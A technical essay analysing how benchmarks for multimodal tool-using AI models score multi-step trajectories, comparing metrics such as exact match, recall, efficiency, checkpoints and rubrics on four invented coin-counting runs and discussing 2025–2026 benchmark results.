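If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a five-step chain succeeds 59% of the time and a ten-step chain 35%. A model that looks reliable at each step can therefore be unreliable over VTC-Bench's longest chains.

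Agentic-MME's results seem to fit this formula surprisingly well. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.6% at Level 1, where the human solution averages 1.21 calls, which implies a 75% success rate per call. At that rate, the formula predicts 50% at Level 2, where the average is 2.42 calls, and 31% at Level 3, where it is 4.07. The model scored 47.4% and 33.3%. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the same calculation predicts 25% at Level 2 and 10% at Level 3, and the model scored 26.9% and 10.1%.

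The calculation also roughly fits Gemini 3 Pro *without* tools, so it doesn't show that errors in tool calls are multiplying. It predicts 18% and 6% for that model, which scored 24.6% and 7.5%. Any errors that accumulate must include some in perception, knowledge and reasoning. The calculation fails for people. It predicts 98% and 97%, but they scored 92.6% and 82.3%, so the individual steps must be harder for them in the later levels.

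The formula also assumes that steps fail independently and that every step is necessary. Several things break these assumptions:

- A model may notice a bad result and try again. If it repairs half its errors, 90% per step becomes 95%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%.
- Failures may share a cause, such as a blurred picture. Suppose half the pictures are so clear that every step succeeds, and on the other half each step succeeds 80% of the time. The average is still 90% per step, but ten steps now succeed 55% of the time.
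- Some steps are dispensable, like Rotate in the coin example.
- Small errors can weaken later steps. If a developer measures Connected Components on perfect masks, the success rate will be too high for a chain that feeds it ragged ones. Here the product overstates the chance of success.

The first three make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts. VTC-Bench provides some evidence of this, as Gemini 3 Flash did better on runs with more than two steps than it did on average. However, a model chooses the length of its own chain and may give up early on the questions it can't solve.

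A low score for a chain can also have quite different causes. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 59% of the time and every step needs work. The chain's success rate is almost the same, 58%, when four steps succeed 99% of the time and only the remaining one, at 60%, needs work.

### Varying the depth alone

Isolating the effect of length requires holding everything else constant. *MM-CondChain* (2026) comes closer to this than the two tool benchmarks, though its models call no tools. The models follow nested instructions about a picture, with a condition at each layer. If the condition holds, the model goes on to the next layer. If not, it stops and answers a multiple-choice question specific to that layer. A simple condition might be that a car is red and on the left.

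Each chain comes in two versions. In one, all the conditions are true and the model should reach the final question. In the other, one condition has been made false by a small change, such as blue for red, so the model should stop there. The score, Path F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two versions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{true}}\,A_{\text{false}}}{A_{\text{true}} + A_{\text{false}}}$$

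A model that always continues gets a low Path F1. On photographs, GPT-4o got 83.9% of the true versions right but only 12.8% of the false ones, so its Path F1 was 22.2.

The benchmark can vary the maximum number of layers and the complexity of each condition separately. "Simple" conditions have at most two logical operators, and "complex" ones have at least four.

| Model | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers | Simple conditions | Complex conditions |
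|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.7 | 53.9 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.5 | 52.6 | 43.6 | 62.9 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 27.7 | 22.2 | 34.8 | 22.2 |

Tripling the depth lowers a model's performance about as much as making the conditions complex at a fixed depth. A benchmark that measured difficulty only by the number of steps would not capture the effect of complex conditions.

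The paper interprets the decline with depth as errors compounding from layer to layer, but the scores support this only loosely. If Gemini 3 Flash succeeds on two layers 70.7% of the time and the layers are independent, it should succeed on six layers 35% of the time ($0.707^3$), well below its score of 47.2. The same calculation predicts 3% for GPT-4o, which scored 22.2. The comparison is crude because Path F1 isn't a probability. We would also expect a gentler decline because a model that assumes every condition is true gets the true version right at any depth, and the false version of a six-layer chain ends at the third layer on average.

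### Grading the abilities separately

EmbodiedToolBench, from *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests models that control robots or simulated agents. It instead splits tool use into four tasks of 100 cases each: deciding whether a tool is needed, picking the right tool from four options, using a given tool, and composing a chain of tools. Errors in one task can't carry over into the next. In the third task, the model writes a query and then, separately, chooses the next action from a real tool output, so a bad query doesn't affect the second stage. In the fourth, the model only lists the tools in order and runs none of them.

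The team describe the four tasks as a "progressive hierarchy of cognitive demand", but the scores (shares of correct cases) don't follow that order.

| Model | Need | Selection | Use | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o did best on the task meant to be hardest, but guessing again distorts the comparison because the odds of a correct guess differ between tasks. The paper describes the first task as balanced between cases that need a tool and cases that don't, but its precision and recall figures fit only if about 62% of the cases need one. Answering yes every time would then score 0.62, almost as much as GPT-4o. Picking one of four tools at random would score 0.25, and a random guess at a whole chain would rarely be right.

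Chain scores also depend on the scoring rule, which counts a chain as correct only if it contains exactly the tools in the smallest set that would do the job. Order is scored separately, as the share of required before-and-after pairs that the model gets right. GPT-5 included 99% of the required tools, against 97% for GPT-4o, and scored 0.98 on order, against 0.93. It scored far lower than GPT-4o on chains because it often added tools that count as superfluous under the reference.

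## How is a trajectory turned into a score?

If EmbodiedToolBench didn't count unnecessary tools as errors, GPT-5 would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on chains instead of far lower. Scoring the same runs under several rules makes the effect of such choices easiest to see. The four runs below attempt the coin task, whose stored answer is seven and whose reference has five calls.

| Run | Calls | Answer |
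|---|---|---|
| A | The five reference calls, with suitable arguments | Six, because the model subtracts one for a background that the tool had already left out |
| B | In-Range Color and Connected Components; the model ignores the specks, which it recognises by their tiny areas | Seven |
| C | Eight Crops and three Histograms that lead nowhere, then the same two calls as B | Seven |
| D | Two Crops, a Histogram, Draw Line and Draw Circle, all irrelevant | Nine, a guess from the original photograph |

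The runs are invented, but C resembles an average GPT-5.2 run on VTC-Bench. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 13.23 tool calls per run, of which 2.22 contributed to the answer.

### Counting the calls

The coarsest scores are counts. Zhu and colleagues report the pass rate, which is the share of questions with a correct answer, and the tool call rate, which is the share of questions on which the model makes at least one call. The four coin runs have a pass rate of 50% and a tool call rate of 100%. Two further measures, a mean absolute error (MAE) and an efficiency, use the lengths of the chains:

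$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|L_{G,i} - L_{T,i}\right|, \qquad \text{Eff} = \frac{\sum_i L_{e,i}}{\sum_i L_{T,i}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $L_G$ the length of the reference, $L_T$ the number of calls in the run and $L_e$ the number of calls in the effective toolchain. To find the effective toolchain, one traces the output used for the final answer back, call by call, to the original picture. Calls off that path don't count toward $L_e$.

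The length errors of the four runs are 0, 3, 8 and 0, with a mean of 2.75. D has an error of 0 because the formula doesn't take into account which tools the model called. A script that called Rotate five times on every question would probably have a smaller length error than any of the eight models in the team's analysis, since many references have four to six calls and the best model was off by 3.02. A model can also match the references' average length and still have a large length error. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 5.04 calls per question, exactly the mean length of the references, but was off by an average of 3.87 calls per question.

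The paper also reports the length error for effective calls alone. The errors of the coin runs then become 0, 3, 3 and 5. Their mean is still 2.75, but run D goes from joint best to worst. The same change moves GPT-5.2 from the largest error of the eight models (9.96) to the smallest (3.01).

Efficiency gives D a score of zero, as one would hope. The ratios for runs A to D are 5/5, 2/2, 2/13 and 0/5. Pooling the calls gives 9/25, or 36%, while averaging the four ratios would give 54%. Pooling gives long runs more weight, and C alone makes 13 of the 25 calls. But it can also include runs that make no calls, which have no ratio of their own.

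But run A is fully efficient and its answer is wrong. On VTC-Bench, DeepEyes, a small open model trained to use tools, had an efficiency of 64% and a pass rate of 29%, while Gemini 3 Pro had an efficiency of 37% and a pass rate of 51%. Tracing back can also count a call that the answer didn't need. Rotate counts as effective in run A because every later call worked on the rotated picture, although the number of red coins doesn't depend on the tilt. Tracing back can also miss a call that helped. A model may use a Histogram to choose colour bounds for In-Range Color, which takes the photograph as its input. A tracer that followed only images would discard the Histogram because no later call used its chart as an input.

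Another simple check is whether each call runs. In M³-Bench, Zhou and colleagues replay the calls and sort them into five outcomes: unreadable format, unknown tool, invalid arguments, resource not found, and success. This helps find models that invent tools or break the format. But all five of D's calls would count as successes, because cropping the wrong corner of a picture produces no error.

### Matching the calls with a reference

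A stricter grader compares the calls themselves with the reference. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, did this for text services such as flight search and weather reports, with 1,228 tools and more than 5,600 queries. Their two basic measures use only the names of the tools. If $\hat{T}$ is the set of tools in the run and $T^\star$ the set in the reference, then

$$\text{EM} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{T} = T^\star], \qquad \text{Inclusion} = \frac{|\hat{T} \cap T^\star|}{|T^\star|}.$$

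Exact match (EM) is 1 if the set of tools in the run is identical to the set of required tools, and 0 otherwise. Inclusion is the share of the required tools that the run contains. The paper's introduction says order also counts, but its definitions of the measures don't mention it. A third measure compares the arguments of the tool calls.

A scores 1 on both exact match and inclusion, and D scores 0 on both. B and C fail exact match and score 2/5 on inclusion, which does not penalize C's eleven idle calls. A is therefore the only run that passes exact match, even though its answer is wrong and two other runs have the right answer.

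Something similar must happen often in TRAJECT-Bench itself. On its harder queries, which hint at what the user wants instead of stating it, GPT-5-mini's trajectory matched exactly 15.5% of the time, but its final answer was right 38.0% of the time. Even if every exact match led to a right answer, about 59% of its right answers would still have come from trajectories that failed the match. The same calculation gives at least 45% for Claude 3.7.

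He and colleagues made their tools suitable for exact matching by removing services that duplicated one another, so that each query would have one definite set of tools. This is harder with image operations, which overlap a lot. One can isolate a red coin by colour range, by tracing its outline or by cropping it and looking. Arguments are also harder to match for image operations. A hotel search in Zurich has one correct value for the city, whereas many different bounds for In-Range Color give the same count.

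M³-Bench has a method that tolerates differences in arguments. Its 211 reference trajectories contain 1,337 calls to tools for tasks such as editing images, searching the web and making slides. Zhou and colleagues turn each call, with its tool name and arguments, into a line of text, and a language encoder converts the line into a vector. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of reference call $i$ and model call $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Only calls to the same tool can form a pair, and each possible pair has a cost:

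$$C_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - S_{ij} & \text{if } S_{ij} \geq \tau_{\text{weak}} \\ \lambda_{\text{pen}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau_{\text{weak}}$ is a minimum similarity and $\lambda_{\text{pen}}$ a penalty. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for pairing the items of two lists, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. The team drop any pair below the minimum similarity and call the remaining set $M$. From its size they calculate

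$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_m |M_m|}{\sum_m N_{\text{gt},m}}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_m |M_m|}{\sum_m N_{\text{pred},m}},$$

where $m$ runs over the tasks, $N_{\text{gt}}$ is the number of reference calls and $N_{\text{pred}}$ the number of calls the model made.

One-to-one pairing means a model can't earn credit for the same reference call twice. If C had called In-Range Color three times, only one of those calls could count. A call's position in the run doesn't affect the pairing, so a model that sets the wrong colour range and later corrects it still gets credit for the corrected call.

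If the arguments in the coin runs are similar enough, A has five matches, B and C have two each, and D has none. Recall is then the same as inclusion. Precision differs between B (2/2) and C (2/13). Pooled precision is 9/25, the same as pooled efficiency, because the effective calls in these runs are exactly the ones that match the reference. If B had isolated the coins with good tools that aren't in the reference, its precision would fall to zero but its efficiency wouldn't change.

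Text similarity is a doubtful measure of whether two tool calls have similar effects. Two Crop calls can differ by only a few digits and show opposite corners of the picture. Two ranges for red, one at each end of the hue scale, also look similar as text, but each can miss coins that the other detects.

### Scoring the order

M³-Bench also has a score for order. For every two matched calls $u$ and $v$ that lie in different steps of both the reference and the run, let $a$ be the step in the reference and $b$ the step in the run. With $Q$ such pairs,

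$$\text{OrdCons} = 1 - \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbb{1}\left[(a_u - a_v)(b_u - b_v) < 0\right].$$

The sum counts the pairs of calls that the run has in reverse order. In the coin task, a run with all five calls has ten pairs. Swapping Rotate and Denoise reverses one pair and gives a score of 0.9, as does swapping Denoise and In-Range Color. The first swap is nearly harmless, but the second means that In-Range Color runs on a noisy picture. The scores are the same because the formula doesn't account for which calls depend on which.

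Zhou and colleagues multiply each run's order score by its recall, so that a model can't score well by matching just two easy calls in the right order. This makes the published order scores easy to misread. GPT-5, the best model in the benchmark, has an order score of 0.290 and a recall of 0.627. Dividing the first by the second gives an average order consistency of 0.46 per matched call, while randomly shuffled steps would give about 0.5. The average is probably this low because many runs had no two matches in different steps and were given zero, not because GPT-5 orders its calls worse than chance.

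The paper's argument similarity scores also appear to include recall, although the formula doesn't. The lowest-ranked model scores 0.011, which would be an odd average for pairs that had to pass a similarity threshold. If GPT-5's 0.583 includes recall, its matched calls have an average similarity of 0.93. Part of that similarity is guaranteed, since the tool names in a pair are always identical. Still, the paper's conclusion that models have trouble with arguments may largely reflect missing calls.

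### Testing the next step instead of the run

All the scores so far apply to a complete run, in which an early mistake affects everything after it. A next-step test removes this effect. The grader gives the model the beginning of a reference trajectory, with the correct calls and observations, and asks only for the next call. *GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 229 questions and 14 tools, includes both this kind of test and full runs. In its simplest form, the next-step score is

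$$\text{Next-step accuracy} = \frac{1}{\sum_i L_{G,i}} \sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{L_{G,i}} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{c}_{i,t} = c^\star_{i,t}\right],$$

where $c^\star_{i,t}$ is call $t$ of reference $i$, and $\hat{c}_{i,t}$ is the model's choice after it has seen the reference up to call $t-1$.

The test can't grade the four coin runs directly, because it puts a model in new situations instead of grading the calls it already made. But we can guess how the models would do if they kept choosing tools as they did in those runs. The model behind A would get all five calls right. The model behind B would start with In-Range Color, where the reference has Rotate, and would choose it again after Rotate, where the reference has Denoise. After Denoise, In-Range Color would be correct. Once it had the mask, the model would wrongly skip Morphology and go straight to Connected Components. After Morphology, its next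 call would be correct. It would score 2/5, although each call marked wrong belongs to a method that works.

The test becomes much more informative with one more position, where the model receives all five correct observations and only has to answer. The model behind A still answers six, which shows that its weakness is reading results. None of the scores based on calls can show this. The drawback is that the model never has to deal with its own bad observations. It may know what to do after a clean mask but not after a ragged one.

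TRAJECT-Bench's basic setting lies between a next-step test and a full run. The model writes the whole list of calls at once, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet, so neither correct observations nor bad ones from its own calls can influence it. TRAJECT-Bench also tests ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools and sees each result before continuing. On the harder queries, with the same tools available, Claude 4's trajectory score (exact match) was slightly higher with ReAct, rising from 44.5% to 46.3%, but its final-answer accuracy fell from 51.7% to 41.8%.

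### Checkpoints

A checkpoint asks whether something that matters happened in the run, and leaves the rest of the route open. In Agentic-MME, Wei and colleagues divide the checkpoints of a task into a set $C_S$ for strategy and a set $C_V$ for visual evidence. The scores are the shares that a run passes:

$$S = \frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{c \in C_S} \mathbb{1}[c \text{ passed}], \qquad V = \frac{1}{|C_V|}\sum_{c \in C_V} \mathbb{1}[c \text{ passed}]$$

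The paper's main text describes S as a score for web search, but an appendix says it also covers the overall plan and the choice of tools. The results suggest that the main text is right. On Level 1, nearly every model's S score is a multiple of one fourteenth (21.4%, 28.6%, 35.7% and so on), which would make sense if only about 14 of the roughly 200 tasks had S checkpoints. Every task involves a choice of tools, so if S covered that choice, far more tasks should have S checkpoints.

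A judge model grades a search using the evaluated model's queries, a summary of the results and the fact the search should have found. It is instructed to be lenient about the wording of the query and strict about whether the fact appears in the results. The coin task has no search, so $C_S$ is empty and S is undefined.

The V score has two parts. $V_{\text{tool}}$ records whether the model called the required kind of tool at the right step. $V_{\text{true}}$ records whether a resulting image contains the evidence. To determine $V_{\text{true}}$, the judge sees only one image and the annotator's test question for that step, and the grader compares the judge's reply with the expected answer.

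A single call or script may produce several images, and the judge examines each of them. If $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the images, $q_c$ is the question and $e_c$ the expected answer, the checkpoint passes when at least one image does:

$$V_{\text{true}}(c) = \max_{j \leq k} \; \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Judge}(x_j, q_c) = e_c\right]$$

Wei and colleagues justify this rule by noting that all the images become part of the model's input, so one good image is enough to give the model the evidence. Under this rule, extra images can raise a run's score but never lower it. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of the images that lack the evidence, a run with two such images would get a false pass 10% of the time, and a run with thirteen such images would get one 49% of the time.

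Suppose the coin task has one visual step, making a colour mask, and the question for the judge is how many large white discs the mask shows. A, B and C pass both parts, and D fails both. A, B and C tie because the checkpoint requires only the mask, however the model made it. If the annotator had added a checkpoint for an upright tray, B and C would lose marks for leaving out a step they didn't need.

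Splitting V shows what kind of mistake a model makes. On Level 1 with code, the small open model Thyme passed 63.3% of the tool checkpoints but only 13.0% of the evidence checkpoints, so it usually chose the right operation but applied it to the wrong place. The split can also expose problems in the grading. In the same setting, GPT-5.2 passed only 7.6% of the tool checkpoints, and Wei and colleagues conclude that it seldom writes image-processing code. But it passed 21.1% of the evidence checkpoints and averaged 5.5 interactions per task with code, and some operation must have produced the images that showed the evidence. Perhaps the tracer that extracts operations from code missed some of them, or the model reached the evidence with operations that the checkpoints didn't list.

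### The price of extra calls

Agentic-MME has a separate measure for redundant work:

$$\text{Overthink} = \frac{\max(0,\; C_{\text{agent}} - C_{\text{human}})}{C_{\text{human}} + 1}$$

$C_{\text{agent}}$ and $C_{\text{human}}$ are the numbers of interactions in the run and in the human solution, counting only calls or pieces of code that produce something new to look at. Run C scores 8/6, or 1.33, and the other three runs score 0. Unlike VTC-Bench's length error, Overthink doesn't penalise B for being short. It also measures extra calls relative to the length of the task, so eight extra calls on a task that needs one would give a score of 4.

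The published Overthink scores don't all follow this formula. The human solutions average 2.15 calls. For some models, the formula gives exactly the published score when applied to this figure and the model's average number of calls. For others, the published score is the model's average divided by 2.15. The table shows both groups, with models using code as the interface.

| Model | Calls per task | Published Overthink | Overthink by the formula |
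|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.50 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.28 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.43 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.72 | 3.59 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.66 | 4.03 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.13 | 5.64 | 3.17 |

According to the published scores, Qwen3.5-Plus overthinks far more than Gemini 3 Pro, even though Qwen3.5-Plus makes fewer tool calls. Applying one formula to every model reverses the order. The scores for the function interface have the same problem.

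Calculating the score from averages also distorts it, because short runs offset long ones. The coin runs average 6.25 calls, which gives an Overthink of 0.21. Scoring each run separately and then taking the mean gives 0.33, because B's short run no longer offsets some of C's unnecessary calls.

### Rubrics and judged reasoning

Some qualities of a run are hard to express as a call or an image, for example whether the model checked a doubtful result. A rubric is a list of criteria written for a task, and a judge marks each one as met or not. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics in its benchmark VisualToolBench, which has about 1,200 questions and six tools. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $r_k$ is 1 when the run meets it and 0 otherwise, a weighted rubric score is

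$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric for the coins might give five points for the answer seven, three for identifying red by a measured colour range, and two for keeping specks out of the count. B and C would then score 1, A would score 0.5 and D would score 0. Unlike a reference chain, this rubric gives credit for handling specks both to A, which removes them with Morphology, and to B, which ignores them because of their size. However, the scores depend on the criteria and weights. If the answer were worth two points instead of five, A would score 0.71.

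A judge using a rubric doesn't necessarily examine the intermediate images. In their comparison of benchmarks, Wei and colleagues list VisualToolBench among those that don't explicitly verify the process. A judge that sees only the model's text can confirm that the text describes isolating the red coins, but the model may not have isolated them.

Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-X*, use general criteria that are the same for every task. Their benchmark has 828 tasks about images and videos, with 14 tools and about three steps per task. Each model writes out its steps in a fixed format, and the graders, chiefly GPT-4o, compare them with a verified trace. There are ten scores in three groups:

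| Group | What the scores cover |
|---|---|
| Single steps | References to the right objects and regions; choice of tool; correct inputs and outputs |
| Reasoning as a whole | Logical consistency; use of context; factual correctness; coverage of everything necessary |
| Outcome | Correct final answer; correct inputs for tasks that generate an image; overall choice of tools |

The last of these, toolset accuracy, is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

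$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat{T} \cap T^\star|}{|\hat{T}| + |T^\star|}$$

A scores 1, B scores 4/7 and D scores 0. C's score depends on whether repeated calls to the same tool count separately, which the paper's short definition doesn't specify. C made 13 calls using four different tools, two of them in the reference. It scores 4/9 if each tool counts once and 4/18 if each call counts separately.

Across the ten models in the main results, Ashraf and colleagues find that models with better reasoning scores tend to give better answers. But GPT-4o leads on logical consistency (0.81), factual correctness (0.79) and toolset accuracy (0.68), while o4-mini gives more correct answers (0.45 against 0.37). GPT-4o also drafted the reference traces, so its lead on scores that compare a model with those traces is hard to interpret. The mismatch is larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.84 for correct tool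 use and 0.62 for logical consistency but got 4% of the final answers right.

M³-Bench combines judges with the matching described above. Four judge models rate how far each run completed its task, and the score is the mean of the two middle ratings. The lowest-ranked model matched only 1.3% of the reference calls, but the judges gave it 0.285 for task completion. Zhou and colleagues warn that judges may accept a model's general knowledge in place of evidence from tools, which is one reason they don't use judges for the matching. It is also possible that the model completed parts of the tasks in ways the reference doesn't include.

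### Ten scores for the same four runs

For the length errors and Overthink, lower is better. For all the others, higher is better.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B = C, then A = D |
| Length error, all calls | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | A = D, then B, then C |
| Length error, effective calls | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | A, then B = C, then D |
| Efficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | A = B, then C, then D |
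| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, then B = C = D |
| Inclusion or recall | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | A, then B = C, then D |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | A = B, then C, then D |
| Visual checkpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A = B = C, then D |
| Overthink | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | A = B = D, then C |
| Rubric with half the weight on the answer | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B = C, then A, then D |

A never ranks below D, and B never ranks below C. Every other pair changes order at least once. Even B and D do, because D happens to have as many calls as the reference.

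Most of the disagreement over A and B comes from the reference. Exact match, recall and both length errors treat the five recorded calls as the standard, so B loses points for the three it left out. Efficiency, precision and Overthink don't penalise omissions, and they give A and B equal scores. C's position depends on whether the metric penalises extra calls. Efficiency, precision, Overthink and the length error for all calls do, but recall and a visual checkpoint don't. The right choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation, since the eleven idle calls matter to someone who pays for each call but not to someone who wants to know whether the model found the coins.

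Combining the scores doesn't settle the matter, because the weights then decide the ranking. Suppose a composite gives weight $w$ to the final answer and $1 - w$ to recall. A scores $1 - w$ and B scores $w + 0.4(1 - w)$, so A comes out ahead whenever

$$1 - w > w + 0.4(1 - w), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w < \tfrac{3}{8}.$$

A benchmark that gave the answer a third of the weight would rank the run that miscounted the coins above the one that counted them correctly with two calls. M³-Bench reports a composite score of this kind, and six of its eight components come from matching calls with the reference.

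## How well do models do, and do they fail at planning or at execution?

In early 2026, the best model got about half the questions right on both VTC-Bench and Agentic-MME. These headline scores count only correct final answers, so they don't depend on how a grader weighs the steps, but they also don't show whether a model picked the wrong steps or carried out the right ones badly. To find out, researchers have given models part of the solution and sorted failed runs by cause, but their results partly conflict.

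### Scores and their dates

The benchmark *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 209 longer tasks that mix image operations with web search. In one, the model has to match a floor across several photos, look up the product online and calculate the cost of covering a room. Experts need about half an hour per task.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the role of a phone assistant with 511 tools, most of which operate simulated apps rather than images. A simulated user sends pictures during a conversation, and the model has to turn what they show into actions, such as putting the right quantities in a shopping cart. Scale AI's *VisualToolBench (VTB)* leaderboard ranks models on the rubric-based benchmark of that name. A run passes VTB only if it meets every criterion weighted 4 or 5.

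| Benchmark | Date | Best model | Score | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualToolBench | October 2025 | GPT-5 | 18.4% | GPT-5 without thinking mode, 17.0% |
| AgentVista | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, 24.4% |
| VTC-Bench | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, code | 51.2% | Gemini 3 Flash, 50.7% |
| Agentic-MME | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, functions | 56.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 52.2% |
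| MM-ToolSandBox | August 2026 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.1% |
| VisualToolBench | Late 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 44.8% | GPT-5.4, 29.2% |

People averaged 93.8% on Agentic-MME. Wei and colleagues let their three human solvers use search engines and image-reading models, so their score reflects some help from AI. With function calls, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 33.3% on the hardest level.

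The MM-ToolSandBox score is probably too low. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passes a run only if it finds no fault on any of five criteria. Three experts graded 100 of the same runs and passed 44, while the judge passed 34. It accepted 32 of the 44 good runs and 2 of the 56 bad ones. If the judge treats Claude 4.5 Opus the same way, that model's true success rate $p$ satisfies

$$0.488 = \tfrac{32}{44}\,p + \tfrac{2}{56}\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.65.$$

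This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is well above the "below 50%" in the paper's abstract.

Most of these scores are for models that now have successors. Scale Labs' current VisualToolBench leaderboard doesn't include any GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5 models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 53.6% and 55.4% on a newer Scale Labs leaderboard, Humanity's Sixth Sense, but that benchmark tests intuitive reasoning about images and videos rather than multi-step tool use. The best VisualToolBench score rose from 18% to 45% in about a year, so newer models would probably also beat the early-2026 scores on the other benchmarks.

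### When tools help

Zhu and colleagues ran all 19 models on VTC-Bench without tools, with function calls, and with code. For the seven proprietary models, tools raised the score in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 4.6 points on average. GPT-4o gained the most, 9.6 points with function calls. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 2.1 points with code. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did 2.7% better without tools on VisualToolBench, while GPT-5 did 11% to 14% worse without them.

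For the 12 open models, tools lowered the score in 13 of 24 comparisons, and the average change was almost exactly zero. A single change of two or three points means little, because chance alone moves the score by about 1.7 points if a fifth of the questions flip between right and wrong from one run to another. But an average of zero over 24 comparisons is hard to attribute to bad luck. Zhu and colleagues conclude that open models are much worse at using tools. Different token limits may have added to the gap between open and proprietary models. The proprietary models could generate up to 65,536 tokens (the units in which a model writes text) in high-reasoning mode, while the open models without a thinking mode were limited to 16,384, and a run with tools uses more tokens than a direct answer does.

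On AgentVista, models differ in which tools help them.

| Available tools | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| Image operations only | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| All | 27.3% | 17.7% |

Almost all of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement from tools comes from search. Adding image operations to search brought it two more correct answers out of 209. Su and colleagues suggest that the model can interpret the unprocessed image well enough to take its search terms from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improves almost entirely through image operations. These differences amount to only a handful of tasks, but they fit the idea that a tool helps most when a model lacks the corresponding ability.

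### Many calls, few that count

Zhu and colleagues published call statistics for eight models. The pass rates in their table match the function-interface results, so the figures below describe function calls and not code.

| Model | Questions with a call | Calls per question | Different tools | Effective calls | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 13.23 | 4.08 | 2.22 | 40.7% |
| o3 | 94% | 9.77 | 3.47 | 1.68 | 36.8% |
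| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 5.04 | 2.72 | 1.84 | 51.0% |
| o4-mini | 77% | 3.63 | 1.77 | 1.04 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 2.26 | 1.81 | 1.38 | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 87% | 2.19 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 38.1% |
| DeepEyes | 66% | 1.90 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 50.7% |

GPT-5.2 makes seven times as many tool calls as Gemini 3 Flash but scores ten points lower. Usually only one or two calls lead to the answer, however many a model makes. Zhu and colleagues describe the rest as trial and error, though some may be useful exploration that tracing back from the answer misses.

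The table gives little support to their further claim that specialised training makes models call tools too often. GPT-5.2, which they class as a general-purpose model, wastes the largest share of its calls, and DeepEyes, a specialised model, wastes one of the smallest.

Models that call tools on more questions tend to score higher, and Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that calling tools helps. But the comparison covers only eight models, and stronger models may simply call tools more readily. GPT-4o called a tool on just 65% of the questions but gained more from tools than any other model.

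A few tools, including Zoom In, In-Range Color, Rotate, Histogram and Connected Components, account for most of the calls, and the pattern is similar across the Gemini and GPT models. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training emphasised these operations, and that models fall back on them instead of choosing the best tool. But the questions also favour some of these tools. The team rotated many of the pictures, and 175 of the 680 questions are about colours or counting, for which In-Range Color and Connected Components are natural choices. A fairer test would compare how often the models and the reference chains use each tool, task by task.

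### Function calls or code?

On Agentic-MME, all 11 models scored higher with function calls than with code. The gap averaged 4.3 points and ranged from 0.3 for the smallest Qwen model to 9.0 for Kimi K2.5. Models also made fewer calls when using functions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, made 4.66 calls per task with functions and 9.28 with code. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of writing code, which includes importing libraries, handling files and recovering from errors. Any of these steps can fail before the model has examined the image.

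Part of that work comes from the harness. In code mode, the model must save each processed image in a set folder under a numbered filename and not use the usual commands for displaying images. A model that has learned to save or display images differently may write correct image-processing code and still produce nothing that the harness can show it.

The gap is smaller on VTC-Bench. Fourteen of the 19 models did better with functions, including all eight versions of Qwen3-VL, but the seven proprietary models gained about the same from either interface (4.7 points with functions and 4.6 with code). The interface that worked better for GPT-5.2 differed between the benchmarks.

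| | Functions | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on VTC-Bench | 40.7% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 on Agentic-MME | 35.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on VTC-Bench | 51.0% | 51.2% |
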